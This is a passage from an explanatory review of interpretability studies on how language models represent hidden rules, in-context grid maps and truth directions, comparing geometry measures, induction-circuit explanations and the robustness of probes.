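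The correct response to each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", is either "left" or "right". After a block of 15 to 32 trials, the correct responses for all four words reverse, and after another block they reverse back. Each session has 10 to 16 blocks and uses its own set of words, so a model can't know from its training which response goes with which word.

### One error or four

Suppose "baf" and "zir" have called for "left", and "teq" and "lom" for "right". Then the responses reverse:

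| Word | Correct response | Learner that infers the switch | Learner that relearns each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| baf | right | left (error) | left (error) |
| teq | left | left | right (error) |
| baf | right | right | right |
| zir | right | right | left (error) |
| lom | left | left | right (error) |
| teq | left | left | left |

Both learners get "baf" wrong because they have no evidence yet of the switch. They differ on the first reappearances of "teq", "zir" and "lom", which the researchers call inference trials.

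An ordinary induction circuit would behave like the learner in the last column. The prompt records each trial as a line such as "baf left $25", where the amount is the reward for a correct response. The circuit can find the last line that began with "baf" and copy its response, so it would be wrong on every inference trial. Its overall accuracy would still be high, at 83%, because it would make four errors in an average block of 23.5 trials.

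### People and models

Screening left 41 sessions from people, 27 from proprietary models and 328 from 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. A session counted as showing inference if accuracy on the first inference trial after each switch was significantly above chance. In a session with 12 switches, this required at least 10 correct answers.

People showed inference more often than models did. In sessions with inference, people were right more than 90% of the time after a single error, and models were right about 80% of the time. The base models that the researchers later trained further showed inference in only 16.2% of sessions. These models were right on 45% of first inference trials, which is slightly below chance but far above the 0% that pure word-by-word relearning would give.

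The screening probably favored people over models. The researchers excluded 17 of 58 people because their overall accuracy was below 80%. Someone who relearned each word separately and made no other mistakes would score about 83%, so a few slips would exclude them. Someone who inferred the switch would make only one error per block, so they could slip many more times and still be included. Models only had to score above chance just before the switches to be included.

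A model could also pass without representing a hidden rule. From the third block on, the prompt contains both sets of responses. If "teq" comes after the line "baf right $25", the model could find the same sequence in an earlier block, where the response to "teq" was "left", and copy "left". Each ordered pair of words comes up about 1.4 times per block, so the model would soon have many examples to copy. This shortcut would fail at the first switch, because the reversed responses have not yet appeared, but the criterion combines all the switches in a session.

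### Two measures of geometry

The researchers looked for a representation of the hidden rule using two measures from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020). Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions absent from its training data. For example, a classifier might be trained to tell the two rules apart on "baf" trials only and then be tested on "teq" trials. The parallelism score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from one rule to the other, with one vector for each word.

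Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the four average activations have one of these arrangements:

| | "baf", old rule | "baf", new rule | "teq", old rule | "teq", new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Unaligned | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

In the aligned arrangement, the steps from the old rule to the new one are (0, 2) and (1, 2). The parallelism score is

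(0×1 + 2×2) / (2 × √5) ≈ 0.89

A classifier trained on "baf" puts the boundary where the second number is 1, which also sorts "teq" correctly. A classifier trained on "teq" also sorts "baf" correctly, so cross-condition generalization is 100%.

In the unaligned arrangement, the steps (0, 2) and (−2, 0) are perpendicular, so the parallelism score is 0. The boundary from "baf" assigns both "teq" points to the new rule, and the boundary from "teq" does the same to both "baf" points. Cross-condition generalization is therefore 50%, the same as guessing. Yet one straight line can separate the old rule from the new for all four points. An ordinary probe trained on all four would be 100% accurate in both arrangements.

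Yang, Saxe and Latham measured much the same properties with shape and color. The reversal study had eight conditions, one for each combination of rule, correct response and reward ($5 or $25). When there are more than two conditions on each side, the parallelism score is the highest result from all the ways of pairing them. It can therefore exceed zero by chance, so the researchers compared it with scores from scrambled activations.

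Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in monkeys that were doing a similar task with pictures. Shortly after a picture appeared, a classifier could decode the current rule from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization there was no better than chance. Information can therefore be easy to decode without having this abstract form.

They also report that cross-condition generalization just before the picture appeared was lower on trials where the monkeys made errors, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each of two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, but these estimates were much noisier and the drop was not statistically significant. The data therefore don't clearly show that success depends more on the geometry than on how well the rule can be decoded.

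### Geometry in the language models

In language models, all three measures of the rule were higher in sessions with inference:

| Measure | Before the word: no inference | Before the word: inference | After the word: no inference | After the word: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Cross-condition generalization | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Parallelism score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

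The scores from before the word appears are higher but less informative. At that point the prompt gives no hint of which word comes next, so trials under the same rule differ only by chance. A classifier that works on some of them should work on the rest, which explains why cross-condition generalization scores almost the same as ordinary decoding. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping the activity before each picture according to the previous trial.

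After the word appears, the activation has to represent both the word and the rule, so the measures test whether the two stay separate. The differences were clearest in the upper third of the layers, where sessions with inference scored 0.18 higher on ordinary decoding, 0.16 higher on cross-condition generalization and 0.06 higher on parallelism. They were weaker or inconsistent in the lower and middle layers.

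A further analysis trained classifiers on one pair of words and tested them on another, as in the small example above. In the upper layers, generalization across words was 0.81 in sessions without inference and 0.92 in sessions with it. A classifier could identify the words themselves almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so sessions with inference did not just have clearer activations overall. Cross-condition generalization in the upper layers also rose over the course of a session, which suggests the model builds this structure from the prompt.

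The rule was fairly easy to decode even in sessions without inference, yet the models in those sessions did not reliably apply it to words they hadn't seen since the switch. They may have represented the rule without using it. But most of the trials analyzed came well after a switch, when the prompt contained plenty of evidence about the current rule, so the rule may have been much harder to decode on the inference trials themselves.

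### The comparison with the hippocampus

The researchers compared their results with a 2024 study of 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients learned which button to press for each picture, then the correct buttons switched without warning. *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that the study recorded more than 3,000 neurons. When patients inferred the switch, activity for the two rules formed roughly parallel planes in the hippocampus but not in the other areas studied.

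The same geometry appeared in patients who had learned the rules from spoken instructions. In *The shape of our thoughts*, members of the team explain that the monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings, so only the human study allowed researchers to observe the geometry as it emerged. The geometry also seems to develop within a session in language models, mainly in the upper layers.

This resemblance is weak evidence that models and brains reason in the same way, because very different networks develop this kind of geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even and whether it was above four. Of the 35 ways to split eight digits into two equal groups, only the two it was trained to report had cross-condition generalization above chance, although all 35 were easy to decode. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task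 Learning* (2024) reports a similar result in recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. Classifiers trained on three quarters of the possible situations worked almost as well on the remaining quarter, and the gap shrank as the networks learned more tasks. Training a network to report the same variable in many situations may be enough to produce parallel geometry.

### Cause or consequence

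The researchers sorted sessions by success and compared their geometry, so the difference doesn't show that the geometry caused the success. The difference may come partly from comparing different models. The statistical test shuffled sessions from all 11 models together, and the sessions with inference may have come mostly from stronger models. Larger models tended to have more regular geometry. The correlation between size and parallelism before the word was 0.66, but the correlations after the word were weaker and not statistically significant.

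The geometry was also less regular on error trials within sessions that showed inference. Differences between models are less likely to explain this, but the result still comes from comparing successes with failures.

To address the question more directly, the researchers trained models in two ways. One was ordinary next-token training on sequences from the task, using nonsense words that did not appear in the test. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 45% to 77%, and the parallelism score rose from 0.48 to 0.64. This shows that learning the task can produce parallel geometry, but not that the model needs that geometry to do the task.

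The other kind of training did not use the model's predictions and changed only the geometry. The researchers averaged the activations for each combination of rule, correct response and reward, then trained the model to make the steps between these averages parallel. For example, the step from "left" to "right" trials had to point the same way under both rules. Inference became 2.7 times as common, appearing in 43.2% of sessions, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose to 63%. Training only the lower layers raised this accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 17 points for the middle layers and 21 for the upper layers.

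These results are better evidence that geometry affects success, because nobody trained the model's answers directly, though the training did use the correct responses. The words that call for "left" under one rule call for "right" under the other. The step from "left" to "right" can therefore be the same under both rules only if the activation combines the word with the current rule, which is also how one solves the task. So the training may have taught the model the answers through its activations, with parallel steps as a by-product. Repeating the training without the correct responses, using only the step between the two rules, would help to rule this out.

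Both kinds of training also changed the models' weights, so neither shows what the original models use. A more direct test would replace the part of an activation that represents the current rule, as Li and Webb did with ABA and ABB. If the model uses this part, its answers to all four words should reverse.

Another task provides some evidence that a model's existing geometry affects what it can learn from a prompt. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models sentences with one of two labels. They chose a direction in the model's own activation space and labelled each sentence by which side of the midpoint it fell on. Models learned the labels well from examples when the sentences varied a lot along that direction, but poorly when the sentences varied little, even with hundreds of examples.

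Xiong and colleagues chose the directions, so a model's success on a task can't explain why its sentences varied more along one direction than another. Directions with a lot of variation may also be easier to learn because they correspond to familiar distinctions, such as whether an action is acceptable. Either way, these models learned new labels most easily when the labels followed distinctions already prominent from training.

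### How new is the task?

Each session uses new nonsense words, but psychologists have studied tasks with unannounced rule changes for decades. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, people sort cards by color, shape or number, and the correct rule changes without warning. Bernardi and colleagues' article, which is freely available online, describes both the reversal task and the strategy of inferring the whole switch from an error.

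Training data can also include such experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) points out that Centaur, a language model that imitates people in psychology experiments, was trained on data that included a task with several reversals. When Centaur faced a similar task with one reversal, its choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all. Having a kind of task in the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will perform it well.

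The base models' low rate of inference also makes it unlikely that they had memorized a procedure for this task. But the models became much more reliable after training on task sequences, which is roughly what Jeremy Howard's view would predict. The words were still new, so the models had learned a strategy that worked for any words rather than responses to particular ones.

The Llama and Qwen models in the reversal study are also much weaker than recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a version of the card-sorting test. The best models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants when the cards appeared as text. The test has a long history, so it is difficult to say how much of this success comes from familiarity with it.

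Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested the same kind of change in a less familiar setting. AI agents handled scheduling requests with three interchangeable groups of tools, and the test changed which group worked without telling them. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the requests. But only 25% of its calls went to the working group, because it kept trying the others. This may be a sensible precaution if extra calls have no downside.

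Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, where 1 means that every call after a change went to the working group. GPT-5.5 could therefore follow the strategy but did not adopt it unprompted. The same instruction barely helped MiMo-v2.5, a weaker model from Xiaomi, whose score rose from 0.13 to 0.15.

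## A grid of words learned from a random walk

In the reversal task, a model only has to keep track of which of two rules applies. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave models something larger to infer, a whole arrangement of words. (The title is short for "in-context learning of representations", and this is a different Park from the one who studied category vectors.)

The researchers placed 16 common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk over the grid, starting at one word and repeatedly moving to a random neighbor above, below, left or right. The prompt listed the words they passed through, without mentioning the grid or the words' positions. After each word, the model had to predict the next one, and any neighbor of the current word counted as correct. This task is called in-context graph tracing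 because a grid is a kind of graph, which is a set of points joined by links.

Sixteen words can fill the grid in about 2.6 trillion ways, even if we count rotations and reflections as the same arrangement. The model therefore can't have learned this arrangement in training, although it did learn all the words.

### A map in the activations

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and plotted the words along the first two directions. As the walk got longer, the plot came to resemble the hidden grid, with neighboring words next to each other. The same happened with words on a ring and on a hexagonal grid, and in four other Llama and Gemma models.

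The map was clearest in the deeper layers. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the walk.

To measure how well the activations match the grid, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word *i* and the sum covers every pair of neighbors on the grid. The energy is low when neighbors have similar activations. It would also be zero if all 16 words had the same activation, so researchers often divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words, neighbors or not.

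The energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues take this order as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They suggest that the model in effect searches for the arrangement with the lowest energy. They also prove that if a condition stops the activations from all becoming the same, those with the lowest possible energy must vary mainly along the grid's natural coordinates. In Llama, the first two components matched these coordinates with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The proof explains why the plot looks like a grid when the energy is low, but it doesn't explain how the energy became low.

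They considered a simpler explanation, that the model just remembers which words followed the current one. If it succeeded whenever the current word had already appeared, its expected accuracy after *l* words on a grid of *n* words would be

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For 25 words and a walk of 50, this gives 87%. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster, and a version that required two earlier appearances didn't fit either. But both versions assume perfect recall after a fixed number of appearances. A model that copies unreliably at first and improves with repetition would fit neither curve, so the mismatch doesn't rule out copying.

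Park and colleagues got more direct evidence from a small intervention. They changed the activation of the last word so that its first two components matched the average for another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Matching three components raised this to 68%. The researchers conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions. Part of the effect may come from the word's identity. If these components help to distinguish "apple" from "sand", changing them could make the model treat one word as the other, even if it has no map of the grid.

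They also tested what happens when the new arrangement conflicts with an old one. They put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order and gave the model pairs of neighbors from it. The usual weekday circle, which Engels and colleagues had found, stayed in the first two components, while the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. At first the model's predictions followed the usual order, but with enough context they followed the shuffled one. The model can therefore represent an arrangement from the prompt alongside one from training.

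### Copying without a map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), published in the blog post track of the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, argues that the model could instead be copying words from earlier in the walk. In an induction circuit, previous-token heads record the word before each position, and induction heads use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbors on the grid, so every copied word is a correct answer, and the model doesn't need a map of the grid.

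Arditi repeated the grid experiment in Llama 3.1 8B and removed attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to the current word's neighbors:

| Heads removed, out of 1,024 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
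| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Setting the outputs of random heads to zero had only a small effect, so the larger drops are unlikely to come from zeroing alone. Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but still rose as the walk continued, whereas without the previous-token heads it stopped rising.

Removing the top 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half but left the map intact, so an intact map is not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads destroyed the map.

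Arditi attributes the map to previous-token heads, which mix each word's activation with that of the word before it. The previous word is always a neighbor, and each neighbor comes before the word about equally often, so the word's average activation includes roughly the average of its neighbors' activations.

A line of four words, A, B, C and D, is enough to show the effect. Suppose their vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between any two is then 1 + 1 = 2, so the distances contain no trace of the order. Adding to each word the mean of its neighbors gives

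A′ = A + B
B′ = B + ½A + ½C
C′ = C + ½B + ½D
D′ = D + C

The difference between A′ and B′ is ½A − ½C, which has a squared length of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The other distances follow in the same way:

| Pair | Steps apart | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A–D | 3 | 2 | 4 |

One round of mixing puts the words in order. The Dirichlet energy over the three links falls from 6 to 2, and its share of the total over all six pairs falls from 50% to 18%. Since simple mixing also produces low energy, low energy is weak evidence that a model has searched for a structure.

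Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and the four-by-four grid was visible after one round of mixing. Llama's individual activations also fit this account. For example, when "math" came right after "plane", its activation tended to lie between the average activations for the two words.

Arditi concedes that real attention heads transform what they copy instead of adding it unchanged, and that a real network repeats the process over many layers, with MLP blocks in between. The account also covers only a task that copying can solve. Its most serious gap is that it doesn't explain why the map appears late. Previous-token heads work from the first words of the prompt, so mixing alone should produce a map early, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Some delay is natural, because a word's average can't reflect all its neighbors until it has followed each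 of them. But the averages cover a fixed-length window, so this can't explain why the map keeps improving once the window is full. Arditi suggests that a theory by Yang and colleagues, in which mixing builds up across both the layers and the prompt, may offer a fuller explanation.

### Removing the map

Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the same model uses the map by removing it, which should have little effect on accuracy if the map is only a byproduct. Ransome collected the map's main directions from ten walks over one grid and combined them into a three-dimensional subspace. Removing this subspace lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace gave 89.7%.

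The random subspace is a weak control, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because Ransome removed directions along which the words vary a lot. Those directions may also help the model tell words apart, which a copying circuit needs to do too.

Removing both the subspace and the top two previous-token heads did more damage than removing either one. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads left accuracy at 28%, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that these heads are mainly responsible for the model's accuracy and that they work partly through the map. This is plausible because the map and the circuit both depend on information about the previous word, so removing one may unavoidably damage the other.

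Another of Ransome's results supports Arditi's account of the map's origin. When the same words appeared in different positions on the grid, the map occupied almost entirely different directions. We would expect this from mixing, because moving a word changes the neighbors it mixes with. The result also means that the model doesn't reuse a fixed set of directions for grid position when it is given new words.

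How much a model relies on induction heads may depend on its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with models that apply the same layers several times and models that grow during training by duplicating layers. Removing induction heads harmed learning from context more in these two kinds than in ordinary models.

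### Pairs that never appeared

Arditi's circuit copies exact pairs of words, so it should fail on pairs that are missing from the prompt. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 2 27B. Each position on a four-by-four grid had four words with related meanings, such as four foods or four animals. At each step, a random walk moved to a neighboring position and showed one of that position's four words at random.

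The researchers left some possible pairs out of the walks. For example, "bread" might come before several animals but never before "dog". When one of these missing pairs came up at the end of a long walk, the model still gave higher scores to words from neighboring positions than to words from elsewhere on the grid. The effect was weaker than for pairs it had seen, but much stronger than after a short walk.

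Exact copying can't explain this, but copying by meaning might. The four words at each position have related meanings, so a head that matches words by meaning could find an earlier "cake" followed by "dog" and predict "dog" after "bread". Feucht and colleagues found evidence of heads that copy meanings instead of exact tokens. Repeating the experiment with four unrelated words at each position would be a stricter test, because the model would have to learn from the walk alone which words belong together. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations, so their result doesn't show that the model uses a map to make its predictions.

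The path of the activations from one word to the next became straighter as the walk got longer. In tasks with separate questions and answers, such as naming capitals, the activations for the answers showed no consistent straightening. The geometry that accompanies learning on a grid may therefore be a poor guide to other kinds of in-context learning.

### When the prediction has to wait

A map would be more valuable if the model could use it for more than continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B could do this. The tests used grids of 16 and 25 words, and lines of the same sizes, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbors instead of a walk.

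They ask whether the map is inert in these tasks or "flexibly deployable", meaning the model can use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

Their first experiment varied only the point at which the model had to answer. In one version, the model's response began with the walk, so the model could continue it immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens came between its last word and the prediction. The models reliably predicted a neighbor in the first version but struggled in the second, even when the walk was lengthened to 1,500 words. Yet the map was about equally good in both versions, if anything slightly better in the second.

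This failure fits Arditi's account well. An induction circuit starts from the current token, which after the delay is a formatting marker instead of a word from the walk. The delay should matter much less if the model used a map of the grid.

### Rules that refer to positions

The second experiment introduced a task called adaptive world modeling. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule that depends on the hidden grid, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. The model then had to apply the rule to another word. It couldn't work out the answer from the words themselves, so it had to combine the examples with what it had learned about the grid from the walk.

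On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time for both the one-step rule and the two-step rule. For the one-step rule, a model could do nearly as well by guessing at random among the words that had appeared next to the word in question. Of the twelve words with another word below them, two have two neighbors, six have three and four have four, so these guesses would be right a third of the time on average.

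This strategy therefore succeeds (2 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ + 4 × ¼) / 12 = 33.3% of the time. Lepori and colleagues give the same baseline, along with 31.2% for the larger grid and 53.3% and 52.1% for the two lines.

The two-step rule also has a shortcut. The six examples in the prompt name 12 of the 16 words, and the question names another, so the answer must be one of the remaining three. A model that guessed at random while avoiding words already in the prompt would be right a third of the time without using the grid.

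The models could often work out the rule itself. When the prompt stated the position of every word, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid. The main difficulty was therefore using what they had picked up from the walk. The map also matched the grid less well for words in the examples of the rule, where the models needed it, than for the same words in the walk.

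Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. By contrast, patching the subspace for inferred concepts in the reverse dictionary task changed the model's answers. But Lepori and colleagues didn't remove or edit the map; they infer that it is inert from the model's failures. If Ransome's result holds up under a better control, the map has some use in continuing the walk but little other use.

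### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues also gave the second task to four commercial models that write out their reasoning before answering (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5). With 1,500 words or pairs to learn from, they did better than the open models. Some handled one-step and two-step rules on lines reasonably well, but the models' accuracy collapsed on grids.

Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the positions, so they too could learn the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. This test was lenient because they didn't have to place any word correctly. Telling the models the grid's size, and that the rule moves from one position to another, improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect.

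Limiting written reasoning to 128 tokens often made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but turning it off sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better, especially at predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning, Flash has to rely on its internal representations, which may be more accurate than its written attempts. They had no access to these models' activations, so they couldn't check whether a map was present. The models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

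### Learning to use the map

The most direct reply so far is *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes Core Francisco Park, the first author of the original experiment. The study put solved puzzles before the one the model had to solve. Each solved puzzle had its own walk over a grid, examples of the two-step rule and a correct answer. The words were names of fruit, and every puzzle placed them differently on the grid, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier puzzle.

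Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used at most three earlier puzzles, all with the same words in the same positions. Matsutani and colleagues used up to 32. Accuracy improved in all nine models they tested, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, and on grids of several shapes. Solved puzzles helped even when their grids had a different shape from the one in the question.

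The solved puzzles didn't improve the map itself. A probe could tell neighbors from other pairs about equally well with and without them, and the Dirichlet energy of the words in the walk hardly changed. But the map moved to different directions in activation space, so a probe trained with solved puzzles failed without them. In the examples of the rule, where Lepori and colleagues had found a degraded map, the words now matched the grid more closely. The models also put relatively more attention on the walk when they answered.

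To test whether the models used the map, the researchers trained a probe to find it, erased the directions the probe used, and repeated this 20 times. For comparison, they changed the activations by the same amount along random directions. This is a fairer control than Ransome's, because it matches the size of the change as well as the number of directions. Erasing the map did more damage than the random changes, and the difference was larger with solved puzzles than without. The solved puzzles therefore seem to make a model rely more on a map it had already built.

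Matsutani and colleagues say this use is partial and accounts for only some of the improvement. The model may also learn shortcuts from the solved puzzles, such as ruling out words that have already appeared in the examples. The comparison with random directions doesn't show what else the erased directions contain. If Arditi is right about where the map comes from, those directions include some information about which words came before which, and a model could chain two such pairs together without representing the whole grid.

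The same approach helped with other tasks. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles where a model must infer how one colored grid turns into another, solved puzzles with different rules raised the share of squares that models colored correctly. This measure is easy to score on, since copying the input grid gets 51% on the first version of the test and 57% on the second. Solved examples from other websites also made models more accurate at choosing the next action on a web page, and other board positions made them more accurate at finding a legal move in Othello.

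## Truth directions when the wording changes

Truth can apply to statements about any subject, unlike a hidden grid of words, which exists in only one prompt. "Paris is in France" and "Spiders have eight legs" share no content words, so a direction that separates such statements from false ones can't depend on the vocabulary of one topic. Researchers have found directions like this in many models, which makes truth a strong candidate for an abstract concept.

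Learning a truth direction may also help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial training set in which each text makes two statements, and an unreliable text is unreliable about both. Distinguishing true from false first statements therefore helps a model predict the second. For example, a text that places Paris in Germany is less likely to place Rome in Italy. Training on even this simple data produces a linear separation between true and false statements.

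### Altering the statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether this separation survives changes of wording in ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. They used simple statements from a dataset called True-False, and pairs of questions and answers from three benchmarks (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA). They then altered the text in several ways:

| Alteration | Result |
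|---|---|
| Typos | One to five wrong, missing or extra characters |
| Punctuation noise | A stray mark every 5 to 25 characters |
| Inverted word order | "Much to learn, you still have" |
| Negation | A grammatical sentence with the opposite truth value |
| Translation | A machine translation into French or Spanish |

They measured how well the model separates true statements from false ones in three ways. Two were probes, one linear and one a small neural network, which read the activation at the statement's final token. For the third, P(True), they gave the model six examples, asked it whether a statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They evaluated all three by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

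For each alteration, the researchers trained new probes on altered statements and tested them on other statements with the same alteration. This tests the model's representation and not just one probe. Suppose that true statements have activations near (2, 0) in English and (0, 2) in French, while false ones are near (0, 0) in both. A probe trained on English uses the first number, so it classifies every French statement as false. A probe trained on French uses the second number and separates the French statements perfectly. So the English probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth in French. But if true and false French statements were both near (0, 1), retraining wouldn't help.

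*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a direction for honesty had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the kind of questions used to find it, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. The direction clearly failed to carry over to the new wording, though a different direction may still have worked for the paraphrases.

Earlier researchers found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues trained probes on negated statements, those probes separated true from false as well as probes did on the original statements.

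### How fast separability falls

In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods started at 0.96 or above on the True-False statements. Scores then fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model, which they measured by its average perplexity. They fitted a straight line to the scores for each method and dataset, and a more negative slope means a faster decline:

| Method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
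|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

The non-linear probe's scores fell much faster in Llama 3.1 70B, with slopes of −1.53 on True-False and −5.30 on MMLU. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly flat slope of −0.07 on True-False.

These comparisons between models are less reliable than the decline itself. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardized, but some are steeper than −1, which is impossible for a fully standardized slope with one predictor, so the values must depend partly on the scale of the measurements. Larger models usually predict text better, and their perplexity may rise less when the text is altered. If the AUC falls by 0.3 while perplexity rises by 30, the slope is −0.01 per unit of perplexity, but if perplexity rises by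 only 10, the same fall in AUC gives a slope of −0.03. The 70B model could therefore have a steeper slope without a larger fall in AUC.

The linear probe's slope for Gemma 3 4B was 0.00 on all four datasets, which is also hard to interpret because the probe may never have worked on this model. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since it started at 0.59 and had little room to fall.

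The decline also appeared on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The non-linear probe scored higher on these questions than on the full set, but its score fell more steeply (a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53). A correct answer to the original question evidently doesn't guarantee a robust representation. But the researchers selected these questions based on the model's answers to the original wording, so it may have got some of the altered versions wrong.

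### Familiar topics are not more robust

Haller and colleagues did not find that MMLU topics common in the training data held up better when the wording changed, which suggests that familiarity with the text is not the whole explanation. World history had a lower perplexity than sociology (8.5 against 16.0), which suggests better coverage in training, and the two topics started with similar AUCs (0.83 and 0.80). Yet the slope was −2.04 for world history and only −0.57 for sociology. The researchers conclude that more training text may not be enough to make knowledge robust.

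Question length may matter more. The five topics with the longest questions have the five steepest slopes, and world history questions are more than ten times as long as sociology questions. A probe that reads only the last token of a long passage may have a harder task.

### Has the model lost the information?

Typos can destroy the information needed to judge a statement. If a typo turns 1914 into 1944, the statement may no longer be true, and no reader could recover the original label. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) left numerals unchanged for this reason in a different study of typos, *At the Edge of Understanding*. Some of the decline that Haller and colleagues measured may therefore be unavoidable. Inverted word order doesn't have this problem because it keeps the words, and translation has it only where the translation is wrong.

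Translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity does not reflect at least one kind of change that matters. As a check, Haller and colleagues counted how often six-token runs from the statements appeared in OLMo's public training data. Across 12 versions of the True-False dataset, these counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, and separability again fell as the text became less familiar. This supports using perplexity as a rough measure of familiarity for the other alterations.

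The most serious objection is that the probes may have been applied at the wrong token. "Much to learn, you still have" ends in "have", which carries little of the meaning. The model may represent the truth of such a sentence at an earlier token, or only once a question requires it. P(True) avoids this problem because it uses the model's answer, and its scores also fell. But in the 70B model, its slope on True-False was −0.37, about a quarter as steep as the non-linear probe's. When asked directly, the model could apparently still judge many statements that the probe couldn't separate into true and false.

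The choice of layers may explain part of this gap. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the upper half of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B fairly well, but they skip more than 40 consecutive layers in the middle of the 80-layer 70B model. They also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. The claim that larger models have more fragile truth representations therefore needs a test with more layers and token positions. The decline in the 8B model is better supported, because all three methods found it.

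### Truth directions of different generality

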